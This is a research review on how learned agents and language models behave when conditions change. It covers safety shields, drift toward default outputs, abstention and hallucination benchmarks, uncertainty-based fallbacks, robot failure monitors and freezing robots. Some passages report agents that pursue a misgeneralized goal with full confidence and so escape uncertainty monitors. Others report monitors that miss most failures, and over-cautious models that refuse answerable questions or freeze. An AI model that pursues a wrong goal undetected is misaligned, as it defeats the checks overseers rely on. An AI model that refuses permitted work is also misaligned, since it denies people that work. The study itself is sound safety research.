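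The rule-based shield made glucose less steady because insulin and food take hours to act. A dose forced at 250 can keep lowering glucose after it has returned to the range. If glucose then drops below 70, the shield forces a meal, which raises it again and can lead to another dose. Kwon and colleagues say this cycle is why the rule-based shield often did worse than no shield. For CPO on type 1 diabetes, the shield raised the standard deviation of glucose from 27.6 to 36.4 per cent of its average.

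With the rule-based shield, the two measures also sometimes moved in opposite directions. The risk index got worse in all 21 results for the successfully trained algorithms, but time in range rose slightly in five of them, including CPO's in the table. The shield probably replaced frequent mild lows with fewer but larger swings, which the risk index penalizes heavily. If the safety constraint covered only low glucose, the shield would instead have made PPO-Lag much safer while reducing its time in range by 5.6 points. Competence and safety move together most closely when the safety measure, like the task, penalizes errors in both directions.

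Kwon and colleagues also tested a graded shift by varying how often patients followed the advice. With the predictive shield in place, patients accepted all, three quarters or half of the recommendations. CPO met both targets at every level. RCPO met both with full acceptance and missed both at three quarters. CRPO's time in range fell from 86.2 to 79.2 and then 76.5 per cent, while its risk index rose from 3.77 to 4.88 and then 5.52. By the strict definition, CRPO's competence failed first, but it missed the target by less than one percentage point, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

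### Temperature, frequency and voltage

Heating a house is similar, because competence depends partly on indoor temperature and safety depends on it too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), an agent trained in simulation controlled the heating in a real house. It generally kept every zone within its comfort range, apart from brief peaks in the bathroom and dressing area that exceeded the upper limit by less than 1°C. Good temperature control and respect for the comfort limits both carried over from simulation to the real house. However, the agent also had to limit energy use, and it could do better on that part of the task by letting the house get uncomfortably cold.

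*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes the same overlap in frequency control for electricity grids. The reward is for keeping the frequency close to normal, and the constraint concerns its stability.

When competence and safety depend on the same variable, competence can decline before safety fails if the safety limit is looser than the performance target. *Reinforcement Learning Based Robust Volt/Var Control in Active Distribution Networks* (2024) tested a voltage controller on local grids with increasing amounts of solar power. The controller held the voltage less precisely, with a larger total deviation from the target, but the voltage stayed within its safe range.

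Some voltage tasks measure performance by a quantity other than voltage. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power systems for testing reinforcement learning, one task is to reduce the power lost in the network while keeping voltages within a permitted band. Agents trained with the IPPO algorithm cut the loss from 0.2052 to 0.1974 megawatts, with few or no voltage violations. The experimenters then narrowed the permitted band but left the agents' decisions unchanged. Violations rose to an average of 4.91 steps per episode, while the power loss did not change.

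Safety failed there while competence held, as the asymmetry claim predicts, but only because the experimenters had narrowed the band. A version of IPPO trained with an explicit penalty for breaking the constraint did worse under the narrower band, with 7.94 violations per episode. The agents probably learned very little from the penalty because the original band was so easy to stay within.

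## Do neural networks become cautious on unfamiliar inputs without being told to?

An agent that stopped acting whenever its surroundings became unfamiliar would usually lose competence before safety. Designers can build in this caution, but some neural networks develop something like it without being designed to. As their inputs become less familiar, their outputs drift towards a fixed default. In one set of experiments on images, this drift made agents decline to answer more often. But the default depends on the training data and the scoring rule. A car that learned by copying human drivers could default to continuing to drive.

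### The best answer for someone who cannot see the input

Many researchers expect neural networks to be erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As images and texts became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), which is the best single answer for someone who cannot see the input:

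$$f^*=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(f,y_i).$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the correct outputs in the training data, and the loss $L(f,y)$ is the penalty for predicting $f$ when the correct output is $y$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, so the OCS is the best output the network could learn if it ignored its input.

If a network estimates people's ages from photographs and the loss is the squared error, the OCS is the average age in the training data. For a classifier that outputs a probability for each class, the OCS is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it assigns 10 per cent to each, the most uncertain prediction possible. For a network that outputs an estimate and a standard deviation, the OCS is the training average with a large standard deviation.

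### Why the output drifts

Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, the features that earlier layers extracted from the input $x$, and computes $\sigma(W\phi(x)+b)$. The weights $W$ and the bias terms $b$ are the same for every input, and $\sigma$ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The input affects the result only through the product $W\phi(x)$.

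The features of familiar inputs occupy only a few of the possible directions, and training tunes the weights to those directions. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, to which the weights hardly respond. Suppose a layer has weights $(2,\,0)$ and a bias of 0.5. Familiar features of $(3,\,0.1)$ give $6+0.5=6.5$. Unfamiliar features of $(0.2,\,3)$ are about as large overall, but they give only $0.4+0.5=0.9$, and more than half of that is the bias. Each later layer weakens the signal further, until the output depends mostly on the biases.

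Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in networks that classified rotated handwritten digits and noisy photographs, and found it was strongest in the later layers. They also calculated what the networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and that output was close to the OCS. A larger network trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same trends when they tested it on sketches and artistic renditions.

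Their proofs cover a simplified kind of deep network with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. There, the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes, so it matches the OCS only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set. If 90 per cent of all examples are +1 but the borderline ones are evenly split, the bias is zero although the OCS strongly favours +1.

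Features do not always shrink on unfamiliar inputs either. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that natural images from outside the training distribution tend to produce larger features than ImageNet images do.

### Where the pattern held and where it failed

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The shifts included blur, noise, clip art in place of product photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and reviews by different Amazon customers. They measured each shift by training a simple classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. The shift score was the average probability the classifier gave to the correct answer on test inputs, so a score of 0.5 meant it could not tell the two apart and 1 meant it always could.

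The higher the score, the closer the predictions were to the OCS. This held for three loss functions and for both of the main network designs tested. In the networks that predicted a standard deviation, that number grew, which suggests that the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the shift score can be high even on inputs the network handles well. If the training set contained cats of every colour and the test set only black cats, the score would be high, although the network might classify black cats perfectly well. In the text result, some of the drift may come from how the reviews were selected. To make the shift larger, the experimenters kept only those reviews by new customers that the network misclassified, and classifiers tend to be less sure when they are wrong.

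Two kinds of input did not follow this pattern. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool the classifier, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the OCS. The same happened when they added speckled "impulse" noise to photographs of faces. The network estimated higher ages as the noise increased, and they suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same faces did move the predictions toward the OCS. A large shift can therefore leave a network's predictions far from the OCS if the change resembles something the network learned to look for.

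Unfamiliar inputs can also produce features typical of familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the features a network learns may not separate the two kinds of input. For example, a network that distinguishes cats from dogs by their ears might respond to a fox exactly as it does to a cat or a dog.

The number of inputs matters as well. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute $x^2$ from a single number between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the output of a common type of network followed a roughly straight line. At $x=200$ it returned about 1,100 instead of the correct 40,000. Rocha and colleagues conclude that networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no internal normalization diverge instead of settling on a constant. A robot policy that reads joint angles and speeds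 resembles these networks more than an image classifier does.

Hein and colleagues, cited by Rocha and colleagues, found that a common type of network becomes arbitrarily confident far from its training data, with its probability for a single class approaching 100 per cent. If the raw scores for two classes are 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 73 per cent. If a more extreme input multiplies both scores by ten, that probability rises to 99.995 per cent. This finding is compatible with the drift, because multiplying an input strengthens features that the weights already respond to, whereas blur or a new drawing style can replace those features with others.

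### When the default is to abstain

Kang and colleagues then tested whether the drift could make an agent cautious. The agent earned 1 point for naming the right class of an image, lost 4 for naming a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-4(1-p)=5p-4,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8.

In one version, a network predicted the score of every option and the agent chose the highest. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class would be right a tenth of the time. The constant prediction for each class is therefore $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$, while the prediction for abstaining is 0. As the network's predictions drift towards these constants, abstaining becomes the option with the highest predicted score.

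The agent can start abstaining after the network's prediction has drifted only a short way. Suppose the network predicts a score of 0.9 for the right class of a clear photograph, and noise moves this prediction in a straight line towards −3.5. The prediction drops below 0 about a fifth of the way there, and the agent abstains from then on.

The other version used an ordinary classifier and named the most probable class. Its probabilities also drifted towards 10 per cent each, but one class was still slightly more probable than the rest, and the agent named it. Abstaining was never the correct label for a training image, so it couldn't become the default.

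The two agents earned similar scores on familiar images from four datasets. As the shift grew, the agent that predicted scores abstained more often and increasingly outscored the classifier, which almost never abstained. Its score was much closer to that of an ideal agent, whose confidence threshold the experimenters had calibrated on the unfamiliar images, than to the classifier's. If a wrong answer counts as breaking a safety constraint, the score-predicting agent increasingly failed safely where the classifier failed unsafely. Unsafe success was impossible, because no answer could be both right and harmful.

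### When the default is to carry on

The value of −3.5 assumes training data that show what happens after wrong choices as well as right ones. The constant for an action $a$ is the average reward $r_i$ over the occasions on which the data record that action:

$$f^*_a=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,\mathbf 1[a_i=a]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[a_i=a]}.$$

Now suppose the data come from an expert who names the right class 95 per cent of the time, whichever class it is. The average score for each class is then $0.95-0.05\times4=0.75$, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining, so a network trained on the expert's record would drift towards answering. The expert scores well by looking at the image, but averaging the scores makes the answers seem good regardless of the image.

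Training a network to copy an expert's actions directly is no safer. A car's network might learn from recordings in which human drivers continued 90 per cent of the time, slowed 8 per cent and braked 2 per cent. On a road unlike any in the recordings, the probabilities it assigns to these actions would move towards those percentages, and the most probable action would be to continue. If the network outputs a steering angle and training minimizes the squared error, the default is the average angle. When half of the drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average angle would steer the car straight at the obstacle. A walking robot that defaulted to its average output would hold its legs in one posture, which could make it fall in mid-stride.

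A car's actions also affect which images it receives next. If it continues into fog, it receives more images of fog, whereas an image classifier's mistake doesn't affect the next image. Kang and colleagues left such multistep problems to future research, naming three common ways of training agents: imitation learning, Q-learning and policy gradients.

*Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined how networks estimate the value of actions, though it concerns unfamiliar actions more than unfamiliar surroundings. It compared networks trained on records in which every action was within 0.05 of the best action with networks trained on records in which every action was within 0.5. The network trained on the near-perfect actions gave almost the same value to every possible action, including bad ones, as one would expect if its estimates were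 averages over good results.

Repeated estimation can make the optimism much worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment with fitted Q-iteration, which learns from recorded data with the same kind of update as the agents that walked into lava on new grids. Where the records contain no example of an action, nothing corrects an overestimate of its value, and each update passes the error on. After 200 rounds, the policy achieved only 24.7 per cent of the best possible value. Caution did not arise by itself in this experiment, but two methods designed to hold down the values of unrecorded actions stayed near 92 per cent.

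Rocha and colleagues add that a network whose output settles on a constant can be more dangerous than one whose output diverges, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible output. An operator would notice if a car suddenly turned its wheels as far as they go, but might not notice if it held its usual speed because its cameras had stopped providing useful information.

### How fine-tuning sets a language model's default

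Language models have a cautious output available for any question, since they can reply that they don't know. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers or with rewards. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that its default comes largely from fine-tuning examples about things it did not learn from the earlier text. The model can't connect those questions to their answers, so it reduces its loss by learning a good blind guess:

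$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in\text{unfamiliar}}L(P,s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the target answer or the reward rule for example $i$. This is the OCS again, but calculated only from the unfamiliar examples.

The experimenters tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on a multiple-choice dataset in which the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. The model's answers to new unfamiliar questions then approached half B and half C. For trivia questions, they fine-tuned a model with "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar example, and it gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen examples instead, the model's replies no longer depended on how familiar the question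 was.

Rewards had the same effect. The table shows two scoring rules for four-option questions and the expected score of a random guess.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Random guess | Behaviour on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | −3 | −1.75 | Guessed |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | −1.75 | Abstained |

The penalty for a wrong answer is the same in both rows. The model became cautious only where abstaining cost less than guessing.

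Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a standard reward model, a network that scores answers during training, greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar subjects. This can undermine training that teaches a language model to be cautious. It is also a counterexample to the idea that the ability to judge survives a change in conditions better than the ability to act. The researchers then trained a reward model on data in which unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores. Language models trained with it wrote biographies in which 64 per cent of the claims were true, compared with 53 per cent for the standard reward model. For plots of books and films, the figures were 80 and 54 per cent. The number of true claims stayed about the same, so the improvement came from leaving out false ones.

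Most public tests of language models encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tests usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses can therefore outscore one that sometimes answers "I don't know". The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

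Their remedy is to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds $t$. With $t=0.8$ the deduction is 4, as in the image experiment. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one fixed penalty builds a single threshold into the model. A penalty of 1, which one recent method uses, sets the threshold at 50 per cent for questions about films and drug doses alike.

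### How often language models hedge

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, on 20 datasets. Many of the questions left out necessary information or rested on a false premise, so they tested caution more broadly than questions about unfamiliar facts would. One asked how much of a drug to give a dog at a prescribed dose per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning made models more competent, but they abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on reasoning tasks but generally even less likely to abstain.

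Newer results vary widely between models, and skill does little to predict how a model will behave when it lacks the answer. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Llama-3-8B correctly answered 44 and 41 per cent of the answerable questions. On questions that called for abstaining, Mistral abstained 94 per cent of the time and Llama only 11 per cent. Qwen3-8B abstained every time it should have, but also on 36 per cent of the questions it should have answered.

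Leading commercial models differ just as much. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis (2025), scores a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as -1 and declining to answer as 0. In late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57 per cent of answers right and a net score of 20. The company revised the questions in October 2026, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the source for the other two rows. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores.

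| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the revised questions, but about two thirds of its remaining responses were wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer correct answers but far fewer wrong ones. With a 4-point penalty for each wrong answer, as in the image experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 would score −20 and Gemini 4 Carbon about +40, although either model might answer differently if told about the penalty.

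### Doubt that does not reach the answer

A network can contain signs of doubt even when it states an error confidently. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to the words of their own answers. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher average log-probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 73 to 86 per cent of the time, yet the models stated false facts as firmly as true ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found signs inside reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable, even though the models went on to answer it.

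A model may use its confidence to decide whether to answer, but still answer when that confidence is too low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B was more likely to answer than to abstain unless its confidence fell below about 39 per cent. With a penalty of 4 points for errors, answering at 40 per cent confidence would lose 2 points on average.

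Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced the choice through ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question $x$, they measured the margin

$$\Delta(x)=z_{\text{answer}}(x)-z_{\text{abstain}}(x),$$

the difference between the model's highest score for a word that begins an answer and its highest score for one that begins an admission of ignorance. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. Margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions, but 27 per cent of those questions still had a positive one, ranging from 11 per cent in the best model to 41 in the worst. For one unanswerable question, a margin of 3.25 made the leading answer word about 26 times as probable as the leading word for abstaining.

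The parts of the network that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, and the parts that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. In the image networks, a fading signal was enough to produce caution, but in these language models, a fading signal for abstaining would leave the model answering. Amplifying the abstaining parts a thousandfold barely reduced the unjustified answers. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network on the activity of both sets of parts to choose whether to answer, it made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins did.

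## Do policies that measure their own uncertainty fall back to safe inaction?

Designers can build caution into an agent by having it estimate its own uncertainty and take a fallback action when the uncertainty is too high. It may stop, wait, ask for help or hand control to a more conservative policy. In unfamiliar conditions, such an agent should give up its task and stay safe, which is the opposite of what the asymmetry claim predicts. In experiments, these agents usually became more cautious, but they were not always safer. In one simulation, an agent with a strict risk limit often stood still, yet it ended up in unsafe places more than twice as often per episode as an agent with a looser limit.

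To prevent harm, an agent has to detect the danger in time, choose the fallback over the task, and have a fallback that is safe in that situation. Suppose a robot detects 90 per cent of dangerous situations, chooses its fallback in 95 per cent of those, and is safe in 90 per cent of the cases where it falls back. It avoids harm in only 77 per cent of dangerous situations. In most experiments, researchers test one of these conditions and assume that the others hold.

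### How disagreement between networks produces caution

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. A common estimate of it is how much the networks disagree in an ensemble like the one Kenton and colleagues built for the lava game. The networks agree on familiar inputs because the training data determine the answer, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) used this disagreement to make an agent ask for help without telling it which action was safe. The agent saw a handwritten digit and chose among eleven actions. Ten named a digit and earned 1 point if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh stood for asking for help and always earned 0.25. The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict the reward of each action, then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters.

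The agent planned for bad cases with a method called k-of-N. At each round, the method draws $N$ networks from the ensemble, finds the $k$ that predict the lowest reward for the current policy, and uses those to improve the policy. With $k=N$ it plans for the average prediction, and with $k=1$ and $N=20$ it plans for the lowest of 20 predictions. Suppose 20 networks are given a picture of a boot, and their predicted rewards for answering 7 range from 0.1 to 0.9, with an average of 0.5. All of them predict 0.25 for asking for help, because that was always the reward for it in training. An agent that plans for the average prediction answers 7, but one that plans for the lowest asks for help.

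| Policy | Asked for help on clothing | Asked for help on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward predicted by one network | about 2% | about 1% |
| Most pessimistic of 20, one plan for all images | 29% | 6% |
| Most pessimistic of 20, separate plan for each image | 89% | 68% |

The same degree of pessimism produced very different amounts of caution, depending on how the agent planned. If it plans for one image of a boot, it can use the network that predicts the worst result from guessing on that image. If it makes a single plan for all 10,000 clothing images, it uses the network that predicts the worst result on average, and that network may be optimistic about the boot. A robot meets one situation at a time, so 89 per cent may be the more relevant figure, but reaching it required a new plan for every image.

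Caution did little harm to the agent's performance on familiar images. All the policies classified 96 to 99 per cent of new digits correctly, and the most cautious one asked for help on only 2 per cent of them. The letters it did not ask for help with tended to look like digits, such as *o*, *s* and *z*. An *o* that looked exactly like a zero gave its networks no basis for disagreement.

The first row of the table seems to conflict with the results of Kang and colleagues, whose agents, without using an ensemble, abstained more on unfamiliar images. The scoring may explain the difference. Here a blind guess is worth 0.1 and asking for help only 0.25, so a predicted reward that starts at 1 must fall 83 per cent of the way to 0.1 before asking looks better. In Kang and colleagues' game, where a wrong answer lost 4 points, a fall of about a fifth of the way was enough.

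An agent also has to learn that its fallback is reliable. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1 per cent of the digits, pessimistic planning no longer made the agent cautious, because the networks had not learned that asking for help gave a small but reliable reward. With 10 per cent of the digits, the agent was cautious again, even more so than with all of them.

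In another version there was no help action, and some answers were riskier than others. Naming digit $a$ earned $a+1$ points if right and lost $(a+2)/9$ if wrong. For a blind guess, the expected score is the same for every digit:

$$0.1\,(a+1)-0.9\cdot\frac{a+2}{9}=-0.1.$$

Naming 9 can win 10 points or lose 1.2, while naming 0 can win 1 or lose 0.2. When shown clothing, the more pessimistic policies chose lower digits, although nobody had marked these as the cautious option.

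The last test was a simple driving game. The agent earned a point for each space it moved forward, and lost 2 points for each space in a ditch and twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road during the test. Policies that planned for the average prediction almost always drove at full speed. The pessimistic policies, which planned for the worst prediction, drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some networks in the ensemble had generalized the collision penalty from the ditch to the road, and the pessimistic policies planned around those networks' predictions.

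These results show that an agent can learn when to be cautious, but most of them do not measure harm. The images of clothing and letters had no defined reward, so no answer to them was right or dangerous. The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about rewards. That assumption fails on a wet floor, where the robot cannot predict how far it will slide.

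### Treating unknown ground as the worst ground

An agent can also plan for the worst case without an ensemble. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, had an agent consider every reward function that could plausibly explain an expert's behaviour. They described each location by a list of features, such as its type of terrain, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The agent does not know the weights $w$. It considers all those under which the expert's policy scores within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best possible policy, and solves

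$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w\in P_R}\ w\cdot\Psi(\pi),$$

where $P_R$ is the set of weights consistent with the expert and $\Psi(\pi)$ lists how much of each feature the policy $\pi$ is expected to encounter, with later encounters counting for less. The paper illustrates this "max-min" rule with two routes. The expert's route earns 100 under one plausible reward and 70 under another, while a second route earns 90 under both. Copying the expert risks getting only 70, so the max-min agent takes the second route.

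In the main test, the expert moved through a 10 by 10 grid with four types of terrain. The agent had to cross a 50 by 50 grid that also contained a fifth type. The expert had never encountered this fifth terrain, so its behaviour put no limit on how bad the terrain might be. The worst case was therefore the lowest weight allowed. The agent avoided the new terrain completely and favoured the same familiar terrain as the expert. A comparison agent, which assigned the unknown terrain a random reward, crossed it.

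A second experiment shows that this caution decreases as the agent gets more information. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with an unexplained coloured block on either side. It first had only the record of an expert who had kept away from the blue block, and that record did not involve the yellow one. The agent stayed in a narrow range between the two blocks. When Huang and colleagues added the record of an expert who had passed the yellow block, the agent moved further towards the yellow side.

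In both experiments the agent was able to keep doing its task because it had room to avoid the unknown feature. If the fifth terrain had surrounded the goal, the agent would have had to cross it or give up. Detection was also easy, since the researchers gave the agent a separate feature for the new terrain. A robot whose camera mistook ice for wet concrete would assign the ice the weight it had learned for concrete, and max-min planning would not protect it.

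### Handing over before the budget runs out

A fallback can be another policy that continues slowly but safely. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called SOOPER. It starts with a conservative policy from a simulator or recorded data. A second policy then learns to do better in the real environment, and the conservative policy takes over whenever the cost could exceed the budget.

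Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. It lets the learning policy act only if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^{t}Q(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Here $Q$ estimates the cost of taking the proposed action once and following the conservative policy afterwards. It includes a penalty, much like the one SPiDR adds during training, wherever the networks in an ensemble differ in their predictions of what will happen next. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6, and discounting is negligible. On a familiar stretch of track, the predicted further cost is 2 and the penalty is 1, so the total is 9 and the learning policy may act. On an unfamiliar stretch, the penalty rises to 3, so the total is 11 and the conservative policy takes over. The switch happens while the conservative policy should still be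 able to keep the total within the budget.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the conservative policy was trained on, and it stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five. They also ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing an action 60 times a second. Over five training runs, it earned roughly twice the conservative policy's reward while satisfying the constraint. As the agent gathers data, the networks disagree less, so the conservative policy takes over less often.

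The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the conservative policy satisfies the constraint under every version of the dynamics the designers considered plausible at the start, and that the real dynamics are among them. If the car meets black ice outside that range, both the estimate and the fallback may be wrong. The method therefore relies on the conservative policy, rather than the learning policy, to handle distribution shift, which is easier with a slow route and a wide margin. Wendl and colleagues also criticize a rival method for assuming an emergency stop that can safely freeze the agent in any state, an action that a car at full speed doesn't have.

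### How often do alarms catch real failures?

Monitoring an agent's uncertainty helps only if the uncertainty rises before the harm occurs. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let agents ask a supervisor for help in CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past the coin to the end of the level. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, moving the coin would not raise the agent's uncertainty, and the agent could pursue the wrong goal with full confidence.

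Monitors for robot arms face the same difficulty. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called MIND that breaks the internal activity of a vision-language-action model into many features, few of which are active at once. MIND keeps the features that reliably match a concept, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close", and learns from recorded successes and failures how they behave when a run goes wrong. If "gripper about to close" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND can report that the robot decided to close the gripper too early.

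In simulation, a randomly chosen failure received a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success about 99 per cent of the time for one of the models. The results on a real arm were less impressive:

| Task | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 8 of 11 | 27% | 1 in 8 successful runs |
| Cups | 8 of 14 | 43% | 1 |

The samples are small, and eight detections in 11 failures are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 40 and 94 per cent. A designer could not assume from these results that the robot would notice most of its failures, let alone in time. MIND also has no fallback action, because Ahmed and colleagues built it to detect and explain failures and left recovery to other systems.

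Different failures may need different detectors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which checks separately for erratic behaviour and lack of progress. It measures erratic behaviour by how much the policy's planned actions change over time. A robot that keeps pushing steadily against a locked drawer would pass that test, so a vision-language model also judges whether the robot is making progress. Raising an alarm when either detector responds catches more kinds of failure but also produces more false alarms. If each detector wrongly stops 5 per cent of successful runs, the two together may stop up to 10 per cent.

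In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many false alarms a robot can tolerate. They saved the complete state of simulated robot arms at many points in each run. From each point they replayed the run repeatedly, either letting the policy continue or first making the robot perform a recovery movement, in which it paused, lowered and released any object it held, and drew back its arm. One policy failed at 66 of 481 task variants. Only 14 of those failures had any point from which continuing would probably have succeeded. Adding the option of the recovery movement raised the number to 34. For the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have saved the attempt. In some other settings, the recovery movement reduced the robot's chances of success.

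The alternative is to stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again. Whether that pays depends on the rate of false alarms. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that would fail, $d$ the share of those failures that the monitor catches, $A$ the cost saved by stopping a failing attempt early, and $F$ the full cost of a false alarm, including the repeated attempt. Stopping is worthwhile only if the share of good attempts it interrupts is below

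$$f^{*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,A}{F}.$$

In the researchers' simulations, a detector that recognized every failure immediately was better than never intervening only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. One real monitor, adjusted to a target of 5 per cent, required 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening. None of 15 comparisons showed a monitor to be better than doing nothing, although the monitors passed conventional tests of detection and timing in 61 of 75 cases.

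However, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted only lost time and resets, and every failure in their data was a timeout. Suppose a tenth of attempts fail, a perfect monitor saves a quarter of a reset on each failure, and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of 1.2 resets. Then $f^*$, the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor is still worth using, is about 2.3 per cent. If each failure would also have done damage equivalent to two resets, the monitor saves 2.25 resets per failure. The loss from a false alarm also rises, to about 1.42 resets, because the repeated attempt may cause damage. With these figures, $f^*$ rises to about 18 per cent. A monitor can therefore be worth using on a robot whose failures cause damage even if its false-alarm rate would be too high for a robot that only runs out of time.

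### Agents too cautious to move

Caution can leave an agent permanently unable to act. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described one version in 2010 as the "freezing robot" problem. A robot crossing a crowd predicts where each person will walk, and its uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts. Suppose the standard error is 0.3 metres after one second, 0.6 after four and 0.9 after nine, and the robot stays at least two standard errors from everyone. The free gap between two people 3 metres apart is then 1.8 metres after one second and 0.6 after four, and there is no gap after nine. In a dense crowd, every route eventually closes this way and the robot stops.

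The people would have stepped aside for the robot, as they do for one another. Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the crowd together, so that the plan accounts for the room people will make. A robot without such a model loses its competence in a crowd but usually remains safe, although it would be a hazard if it froze in front of an emergency exit.

Robots can also stop for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. A safety filter is a shield that changes each command as little as possible to keep the robot within its constraint. If a robot always drives straight towards a goal on the far side of a long wall, the filter removes the part of each command that would push the robot into the wall and leaves the part that runs along it. The robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal. There the whole command points into the wall, so the filter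 removes all of it and the robot stays still. Engineers call such a point an undesired equilibrium. If someone pushes the robot sideways, it slides back.

Whether the robot stays stuck depends on the obstacle's shape. The filtered command also falls to zero at a point in front of a round pillar, but the slightest sideways push there sends the robot around the pillar to its goal. Kenton and colleagues' blocker made the agent fail tasks in the lava game because it raised false alarms, whereas the filter at the wall blocks only movements that would cause a collision. To reach its goal, the robot needs a planner that can find the end of the wall.

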